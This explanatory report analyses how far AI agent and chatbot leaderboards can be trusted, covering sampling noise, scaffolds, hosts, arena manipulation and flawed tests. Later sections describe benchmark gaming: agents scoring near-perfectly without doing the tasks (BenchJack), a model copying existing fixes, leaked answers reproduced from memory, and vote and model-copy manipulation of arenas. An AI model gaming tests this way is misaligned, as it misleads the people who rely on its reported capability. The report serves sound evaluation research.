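| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Correction for first place (points) | Entries in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| tau2-bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| tau2-bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 2.20 | 5 |
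| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, answers to users' requests | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

The number of tasks explains much of the pattern but not all of it. The retail and telecom parts of tau2-bench have the same number of tasks, but the telecom leader was well ahead of the other agents, so luck explains little of its lead.

To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They used one half to rank the agents and calculate the correction, and the other half to score the same agents again. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the systematic error in the top-ranked agent's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

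The improvement was uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, the error in the first-place score fell from 1.96 points to 0.18, but the second-place score went from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 too low. The method corrects the average bias at each rank but cannot detect how lucky a particular agent was. In the simulation, the root-mean-square error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. The correction gives a buyer a more realistic expectation of the leader, but it does little to show whether another agent is better.

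### Which agents can the data separate?

In the same random draws, the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of places that covers at least the middle 80% of its results, and both leaders' ranges run from first to sixth.

They then group the entries into tiers, each made up of entries whose order the data can't settle. Starting at the top, they add entries to a tier one by one as long as all the ranges in it share at least one place. The leading tier of SWE-bench Verified had 13 entries, whose ranges all included sixth place.

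The size of a tier depends on the method. The leading tier grew to 15 entries with ranges that cover 90% of the results, and to 29 with ranges that cover 99%. Problems from the same code repository may also resemble one another. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that this effect is mild, with differences between repositories accounting for about 3.4% of the variation in a typical entry's results. But when Xu and colleagues let results from the same repository rise and fall together, the leading tier shrank to four entries. They regard this as a stress test, because 12 repositories are too few for a dependable estimate. Even then there was no clear winner, and the entry in third place came first slightly more often than either leader.

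Huang compares systems two at a time and names a winner only if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero and the measured difference is at least 2 points. Without the 2-point minimum, a very large benchmark could produce a statistically clear winner by 0.3 points, which would hardly justify changing supplier. Huang offers 2 points as a default when nobody has worked out how large a difference would matter. A firm that knows what switching would cost should set its own margin.

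Huang also found that the winner can change with the mix of tasks. SWE-bench has many more problems from some repositories than from others, so Huang recalculated the scores with equal weight for each repository. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the two leaders, fell from 79.2% to 76.8%. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, which had been just behind at 78.8%, took first place with 78.0%.

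The ten highest-ranked entries form 45 pairs. Huang found a stable winner in five of them. In one other pair the winner depended on the task mix, and the remaining 39 were unresolved. But if all ten systems were equally good, 45 separate tests at the 95% level would produce about two false winners on average. When Huang widened the intervals to account for this, none of the 45 pairs had a clear winner.

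Part of this result comes from weighting repositories equally, which makes a few problems from a small repository count as much as many from a large one. The 95% interval for Live-SWE-agent's reweighted score is about 14 points wide, compared with about 7 for its ordinary score. But Xu and colleagues, who counted every problem equally, also found that most of the leading entries were too close to separate. More tasks wouldn't necessarily separate these pairs, because some of the true differences may be smaller than 2 points.

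Huang's method can also measure how far the task mix would have to shift before a lead disappeared. Suppose Agent A is 4 points better on web applications, which make up 60% of a benchmark, and Agent B is 5 points better on data tools, the other 40%. Agent A leads overall by 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 points. Shifting about 4.4 percentage points of the mix from web applications to data tools would erase that lead, and a firm that does equal amounts of both would do better with Agent B. Huang's figure, the sign-flip radius, is twice as large because it adds the share that one kind of task loses to the share that the other gains. If Agent A were better at both kinds of task, no shift between them could reverse the order.

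### Is the choice within a tier harmless?

When the data can't show which of two agents is better, a buyer often loses little in measured score by picking either one. In the simulation with true rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the weaker agent won 43% of the time, but it was only half a percentage point worse. A buyer who always picked the winner would lose about 0.2 points on average compared with always picking the better agent.

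On a small benchmark, though, agents in the same tier can differ widely. An agent that solves 70% of 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points, so two agents' true success rates could differ by 10 points without the data showing a clear winner. The benchmark then has too few tasks to rank them, and choosing the worse agent could mean about 10 more failures in every 100 tasks.

Even on a large benchmark, agents in the same tier are similar only in their scores. The two agents that disagreed on 82 problems had almost the same score, but a firm's work may resemble the problems that only one of them solved. The top three entries in February also came from different suppliers; two used Claude and the third used a model from ByteDance. Price, contract terms and data handling could all matter more to a buyer than a 0.4-point difference in score.

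Agents with the same score can also differ in consistency, like Agents S and E in the earlier example. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes two models that each scored 0.80 on their best run. One of them, a Qwen model, scored only 0.10 on another run.

### Reading a table in tiers

Readers can make rough tiers themselves if they know the scores and the number of tasks. Using the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, these are the approximate leads that one agent needs over another:

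| Number of tasks | Lead needed at a score near 80% | Lead needed at a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 14 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Any agent closer to the leader than this belongs in the leading group. In the February table, that group included the three systems tied for fifth at 76.8%. It should be drawn generously, because the leader's score is probably a little too high, which makes its lead look larger than it is. An agent just outside the group may also be no worse than the last one inside it.

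The rule assumes that each agent made one attempt per task and that the grading is reliable. When AI judges do the grading, the uncertainty can be much larger, because results also depend on which model is the judge and how its instructions are worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) accounted for both in two applications. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the error bars should have been two to three times as wide.

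Published error bars don't always show whether one agent is better than another. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's SWE-bench Verified page, they run from an agent's lowest score to its highest across repeated runs, so an agent with only one run would have no bar. They show variation between runs but leave out the uncertainty from which problems happen to be in the benchmark. Even when error bars include both, an overlap doesn't prove that two agents are tied, because a paired comparison of their results on each problem can sometimes show a difference.

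Large gaps in score usually persist when agents are tested again. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, ran eight agents three times on each task. The same agents came first, second and last in every round. The order changed only between third and fourth place, where the average scores were 26.2% and 25.6%, and among fifth to seventh, where they ranged from 17.8% to 20.7%. Every round used the same tasks, so these results don't show whether the order would hold on different ones.

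Both analyses of SWE-bench Verified are now dated. Xu and colleagues used the leaderboard of February 2026, and Huang downloaded 134 entries on June 2. Newer models have since replaced those behind the leading systems, so the tiers don't show which agent to buy today. Changes to the test can also make old scores misleading. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench Verified page that upgrading its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. The arithmetic still applies to any new table with 500 tasks, although the standard error falls as scores rise, to about 1 point at a score of 95%.

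A firm that wants a shortlist should therefore end it at a clear gap in the scores instead of at a round number. In February, a "top five" would have split the three-way tie for fifth place and left out eight of the 13 systems in the leading tier.

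## Does a rank belong to the model or to the software around it?

Even a clear gap between two leaderboard entries may not mean that one model is better, because each entry is a model in a particular scaffold. Suppose Model P solves 70% of tasks in scaffold X and 66% in scaffold Y, while Model Q solves 64% in X and 72% in Y. A leaderboard that runs every model in X ranks P first. A firm that picks P from that leaderboard but runs it in Y will solve 66% of such tasks, when it could have solved 72% with Q.

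Scaffolds can move scores by this much. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold shifted results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. But a scaffold changes the models' order only if it helps some more than others, and Hardy and colleagues estimated how much the gains differ between models.

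### Separating the model from the scaffold

The study used generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. A student's mark on an essay depends on the student, the question and the examiner, and some students do better with certain examiners. In agent tests, the scaffold affects scores much as an examiner does.

The data were 29,923 attempts at tasks from HAL's nine benchmarks, each recorded as a success or a failure. For each benchmark, Hardy and colleagues split the log-odds of success (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success) into parts:

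log-odds of success = average + task + model + scaffold + task × model + task × scaffold + model × scaffold.

The single terms cover overall differences in task difficulty, model strength and scaffold quality. The product terms are interactions. For example, the model × scaffold term is high when a model gains more from a scaffold than other models do. Models P and Q both average 68% over the two scaffolds, so the difference between them in either scaffold comes entirely from this interaction.

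The next step is to estimate the variance of each term, meaning how widely it varies, and to sort the variances into signal and noise. Signal is variation that ought to decide the order, and noise is variation that can change the order for irrelevant reasons. Then

ranking reliability = signal / (signal + noise),

which runs from 0 to 1. This is the reliability of a ranking, not of an agent. The ratio is also the square of a correlation, so a ranking reliability of 0.44 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 between the measured scores and those the models would get over all the relevant conditions.

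For a ranking of models, the formula is

ranking reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(task × model)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + R/(n × s)],

where V is the variance of a term, n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds in which each model runs.

- V(model) is the signal: how much models differ on average over tasks and scaffolds.
- V(task × model)/n is noise from the choice of tasks, which may happen to suit some models. It shrinks as the benchmark gets longer.
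- V(model × scaffold)/s is noise from the choice of scaffold. Only more scaffolds can reduce it.
- R/(n × s) is everything else, including luck in a single attempt. More tasks and more scaffolds both reduce it.

The general effects of tasks and scaffolds don't appear, because they raise or lower all models together if every model faces the same conditions.

A buyer of complete systems needs a different ratio. The scaffold is part of the purchase, so V(scaffold) and V(model × scaffold) count as signal, and only the choice of tasks and luck in the attempts add noise.

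### Complete systems rank more reliably than models

On all nine benchmarks, the ranking of complete systems was very reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, the same data gave anything from 0.148 to 0.841. Six of the benchmarks show the range:

| Benchmark | The agent's work | Ranking of systems | Ranking of models | Ranking of models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing results from scientific papers | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
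| tau-bench Airline | Serving a simulated airline customer | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software bugs | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Solving programming-contest problems | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| AssistantBench | Finding information on the web | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Carrying out tasks on live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

A firm buying a finished agent can expect the broad order of the leaderboard to hold on more tasks of the same kind. For choosing a model alone, CORE-Bench Hard gives a fairly dependable order, but Online-Mind2Web gives very little guidance.

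More tasks would hardly help, because they can't reduce the noise from the match between models and scaffolds. The largest possible gain is 0.097, on tau-bench Airline. For Online-Mind2Web, by the formula, running every model in a second scaffold would raise the figure from 0.148 to roughly 0.26, while an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These figures are close to those for models because the model figures are for models tested in just one scaffold each, which makes the two formulas almost identical.

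These estimates are rough. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. On USACO, the 13 models were run in only 14 model-scaffold combinations, so almost none ran in both scaffolds. Most benchmarks also used a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. Two general-purpose products may be more alike, so switching between them might change the models' ranking less than these figures suggest.

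The scaffold also affects which tasks an agent gets right. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, although neither clearly matters more for the average score. A new scaffold could therefore leave an agent's score at 80% but change which tasks it fails. A firm that had learned which cases to give to a person would then have to relearn them.

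### What pooling benchmarks adds

Hardy and colleagues fitted all nine benchmarks together to see how well a leaderboard can rank models for agent work in general. This adds another source of noise because some models do unusually well on particular benchmarks. They project a ranking reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same total number come from nine.

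Their published variances show where the gain comes from. Here they are in the formula for about 1,100 tasks and one scaffold:

| Source of variation | Variance | Contribution with one benchmark | Contribution with nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (signal) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model × scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model × scaffold × benchmark | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
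| Tasks and luck in attempts | 4.06 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Ranking reliability | | 0.46 | 0.76 |

The results differ slightly from 0.44 and 0.75 because the table uses one best estimate for each variance instead of the full range of plausible values. Tasks and luck cause most of the variation in a single attempt, but they average out almost completely over 1,100 tasks. Using nine benchmarks cuts two of the other noise terms to a ninth, which leaves how well each model suits its scaffold as the main source of noise. If each model ran in three scaffolds, the same calculation would give about 0.88.

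Pooling can also save money. HAL's full set of tests cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues checked their model estimates against results on four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models are in the same order. Tau averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores, meaning about 89% and 73% of pairs were in the same order. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and the improvement wasn't statistically clear on any of them.

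### Why a reliable ranking can have an undecided top

System rankings are highly reliable even though the data couldn't separate most pairs in SWE-bench's top ten, because reliability depends on how large the noise is relative to the spread of true success rates across the whole list. Suppose the true success rates of all systems on a leaderboard have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The ranking reliability is 15² / (15² + 1.8²), or about 0.99. If the true rates of the top ten have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the reliability among those ten is 1² / (1² + 1.8²), or about 0.24.

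HAL's data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues drew 15 tasks at random from each benchmark, ranked the models on those tasks, and repeated this 500 times. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking on all tasks, but models moved by about four places on average, and a different model came first in one draw out of six. Such a ranking can rule out clearly weak models, but a buyer can't rely on it to choose among the best few.

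A benchmark can become less reliable even if its tasks don't change. As the leading models get closer in ability, the differences between their scores shrink, but the noise in those scores stays the same.

Scores can also change when the ranking doesn't, because a harder set of tasks can lower every system's score without changing their order. Hardy and colleagues concluded that HAL's data contain too little signal to produce any dependable absolute score.

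### Run settings and cost

The way a benchmark is run can matter more than the choice of model. Huang examined public results from tau2-bench, which reports OpenAI's o4-mini separately under four settings, called run modes, for its telecom tasks. On the first attempt, o4-mini solved 42.1% of the tasks in one mode and 98.9% in another. One model on one set of tasks can't show what is typical, but a buyer who saw only the 98.9% score could badly misjudge how o4-mini would perform in a different mode. Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised the scores of four comparable systems by 18 to 20 points.

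Huang also tested whether cost would change the choice among those four systems, using the formula

value = success rate − λ × cost per task in dollars.

With λ at zero, cost doesn't matter, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first. o4-mini overtook it once λ passed 0.0514, the point at which an extra dollar per task cancels out 5.14 percentage points of success. Claude was therefore the better choice for a buyer who valued a successful task at more than about $19.50 (1/0.0514), and o4-mini was better for anyone else. An insurer that saves $8 on each letter an agent handles correctly should choose o4-mini, while one that saves $50 should choose Claude.

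The $19.50 threshold is uncertain because none of the four systems clearly beat another on success alone. The formula also leaves out damage from failures, and both models date from the first half of 2025.

### The same model from different hosts

Many companies can host the same open-weight model and sell access to it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured such services in the last quarter of 2025. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the official price. But hosts varied widely in speed, in how much text they accepted, and in how they handled errors. Some were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on almost 5%. Some failed requests returned a success code and an empty reply, which an agent could mistake for an answer.

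Hosts also support different interfaces. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, 12.2 offered a given model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, but only 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one. A firm whose scaffold needs the Anthropic format has far fewer hosts to choose from. The study didn't measure the quality of answers. Several of its authors also work on AI Ping, the service that supplied the data. AI Ping routes requests between hosts, so it has an interest in showing that they differ.

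*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured the accuracy of 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Their composite quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6, and their accuracy on the mathematics contest AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. Much of the gap came from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper and faster to run. On AIME, the six quantized versions scored 9 points lower on average than the 13 full-precision ones.

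Some reported differences of this kind are probably noise. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026), a review of published results for quantized models, shows that many reported changes in accuracy are smaller than the sampling noise of the tests. AIME 2025, for example, has only 30 questions, so one question is worth more than 3 percentage points. Different outputs also don't prove that the service is worse. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference version and found substantial differences, but notes that these can come from harmless choices, such as a different template for formatting conversations.

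Faulty hosting can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different hosts and concluded that the host was the biggest source of variation in the results. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others on GPQA Diamond's science questions, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, cut answers short, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels.

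Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. An application that kept trying might lose less accuracy but take longer.

Agents are especially vulnerable to hosting mistakes because they depend on tools. The programmer Simon Willison says that developers train models on specific conventions for calling tools, which a host has to reproduce exactly. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

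### What must match before a rank applies

A rank applies directly to a purchase only if the buyer will run the same system that was ranked. The model version, reasoning effort, scaffold (including its tools and stopping rule) and number of attempts must all match, as must the way people reach the model, the computing resources and the benchmark version. The host must also serve the model equally well.

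A firm that buys chat subscriptions for its staff may not get the performance shown on a leaderboard, because most benchmarks reach models through an API, the interface that programs use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat interface. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, and the systems' ranking sometimes changed. Providers don't disclose exactly which version answers in a chat window, so part of the gap may come from different versions. The researchers also switched off tools such as web search where they could, which may have made the chat products look worse than they are in everyday use.

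Computing resources affect scores on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents scored 6 points higher with the most generous setup than with the least generous one. Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its limits on time, processing power and memory. A firm that sets tighter limits than the benchmark's should expect lower scores.

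Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable, even when the ranking of agents is stable. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, as they report in *Benchmarks as Software*, and released the fixes as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking changed little (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958). A new agent scored on 2.1 could therefore seem much better than an older one scored on 2.0 when the two are equally good.

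A firm that buys a finished agent should look for that product, not just its model, on a leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists results for combinations such as a model in Claude Code or Codex CLI. A firm that builds its own scaffold should favor models that do well in several scaffolds, because their lead is less likely to depend on one of them. It should also expect its first version to perform worse than an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index might suggest, because Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings and hosts.

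## Can rankings be gamed, and are the tests sound?

Even a buyer who runs exactly the system that a leaderboard ranked can be misled if the ranking is distorted. A developer may have entered its luckiest version, the test may contain faults or leaked answers, or the grader may accept bad work. These problems mislead a buyer who only compares agents if they help some agents more than others. A problem that shifts every score equally leaves the order unchanged, as a harder set of tasks can, but it still matters to someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent.

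### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, let some developers test many versions of a model privately and put only one on the public board. They combined records of 2 million battles (the arena's head-to-head votes) covering 243 models from 42 providers. In battles they collected themselves in early 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs.

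Testing many versions of a model helps a developer even if all of them are equally good, because the developer can publish the one that scored highest by luck (the winner's curse). To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

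LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer that can keep the higher score still benefits from the noise. LMArena estimated this gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, far less than the 100 points Singh and colleagues reported from a simulation. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, attributes much of the disagreement to what each side counted. The simulation let the versions differ in true quality, so part of the gain came from finding a better model, which deserves its higher score if the developer then releases it.

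Even 11 points would have lifted the second-place model to first in Arena's November 2026 table. The advantage from luck shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so the same estimate implies about 19 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now requires. Votes cast after the release dilute this advantage. If Arena pools them with an equal number of earlier votes, half of it remains.

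The arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison replied that this skips the main point, because the developer can see the private scores before choosing which model to release. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which enters models on the board, and the arena depends on people trusting its rankings.

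Private testing also gives a developer more of the arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena answered that open models received 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%.

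Researchers tested whether training on arena conversations helps by training three copies of a small model, with those conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of their comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so the arena data hadn't made them more capable in general. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge, not arena voters, decided the Arena-Hard comparisons. The experiment shows that practice on arena prompts can improve results on arena prompts, but it doesn't show how many leaderboard places any real developer gained this way.

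### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score of 1417. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), credited the score to an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. It gave longer and more engaging answers than the version Meta released. In a statement that Willison reproduced, the arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference".

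The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd when the arena tested it. The Decoder also noted that score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places makes the gap look larger than it was. Still, a firm that chose Maverick for its second place would have run a different model from the one voters liked. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

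Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from votes cast before a release are preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the arena had almost stopped showing to voters, although it listed only 47 as retired.

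The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and no longer mentions an option for developers to choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for the test. The new rules therefore largely prevent a repeat of Maverick, but developers can still select among versions, because they can test several privately and withdraw any of them. A buyer can avoid much of the effect of this selection by waiting until a score is no longer preliminary.

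### How the other models in an arena affect a rank

A model's place can also change because of which other models are on the board. Suppose an arena has four models, every pair meets equally often, and voters prefer Models A and B at these rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average | Average after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 48% | 80% | 50% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
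| Model B | 52% | – | 60% | 80% | 64.0% | 63.0% |

With equal numbers of battles, the Bradley-Terry method ranks models by average win rate, so B leads. If someone then adds a copy of C, a model that A beats unusually often, A takes the lead, even though no voter has changed their mind about A or B and B still beats A head to head.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of more than 100,000 arena votes on 55 models. For each model, they looked for the rival whose copies would help it most, then added ten copies of that rival. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, but most gains were between one and seven places.

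The same thing can happen without bad intent. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. Including a family could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Removing the same number of random battles also moved models, so having fewer votes explained some of the effect, but not all of it. Claude models had the largest influence, probably because one of them had taken part in more battles than any other model.

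Dishonest users can do more. In the same data, slanted votes moved models up by as many as 20 places and slanted choices of prompt by as many as 15, with at most 10,000 extra votes. Combining added models with slanted prompts moved one model up 45 places. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try any of this on a live board. The number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and Arena's main text board has more than 5 million. Its smaller boards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the data set and so easier to influence.

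Models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores were the easiest to move up the rankings. Treating such a cluster as one tier therefore protects a buyer against manipulation as well as luck.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested a defense that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this defense, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The defense therefore makes large jumps harder but leaves small shifts about as easy as before.

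### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Fixed benchmarks don't depend on voters, but their tests can be wrong. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

Many tests reject correct work. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these cases, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One test requires a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

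OpenAI reviewed only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%.

The other reason is that the answers have leaked. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description. In one case, Gemini did so from the problem's ID alone.

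Either fault could leave the ranking unchanged if it affected every model equally, but together they can change it. An agent that has never seen the original fix will probably fail a test that requires an unstated name, while one that remembers the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced a parameter the description never asked for. Scores therefore partly reflect memory, and OpenAI didn't measure how much each model gained, so a buyer can't correct the rankings for this. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI's SWE-bench page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

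OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The tasks the filter didn't flag weren't reviewed further, so the true number could be higher.

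Overly strict tests and vague or misleading instructions lower scores by causing good work to fail, while tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete work pass. The best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, about 587 tasks passed, but only 531 were sound even by the lower count of broken tasks, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. Those passes could reflect good guesses, incomplete fixes or leaked answers, each of which could favor a different model.

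If no agent could pass the broken tasks, the agents' order would stay the same but the gaps between their scores would shrink. With 30% of tasks impossible, a 10-point lead on the sound tasks would become a 7-point lead overall. The ranking would also be noisier, as with any shorter benchmark.

### High scores without doing the work

Some benchmarks can also give full marks to an agent that hasn't attempted the work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated system that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses. The University of California, Berkeley team that built it ran it on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and tests of web and desktop work, and found 219 flaws. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. An earlier Berkeley test reached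 100% on six of eight benchmarks, according to Buntz (2026) in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original tricks, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Three rounds of repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. On the others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the repairs cut the share by half at most. Those benchmarks need a deeper redesign because they don't separate the agent well enough from the software that grades it.

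These results show what a cheating agent could score, but they don't measure how often the agents on leaderboards cheat. Wang and colleagues do cite one case, IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied existing fixes for about a quarter of its correct answers. If it had failed those problems, its score would have been about 61%.

If every agent used the same loophole, all the scores would approach 100% and the ranking would obviously be useless. A loophole used by only a few agents is harder to notice because the table still looks normal. A buyer can't detect this from the scores and needs the published records of what the agent did, or assurance that someone has checked them.

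### When the grader picks the winner

Even when the tasks are sound and no agent games them, a person or program has to decide which attempts succeeded. AgentRewardBench allows graders to be compared because human experts and automatic graders assessed the same attempts at web tasks. Huang reanalyzed 1,302 attempts by four agents and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first by the experts' verdicts, while GPT-4o ranked first when an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading.

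If we take the experts' judgments as correct, the AI judge passed 18.0% of failed attempts and overstated the average success rate by 7.9 points. A second grader, which checked results automatically without an AI judge, rejected 42.3% of successful attempts and understated the average by 8.6 points. Each grader reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

These error rates alone don't explain the reversals. If an agent's true success rate is p, and a grader rejects a share m of its successes and passes a share f of its failures, then

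measured success = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (1 − m − f).

If m and f are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, an agent with a higher p always gets a higher measured score, but the gaps between agents shrink. Huang's figures imply that the judge also rejected about 18% of successes, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 6.4.

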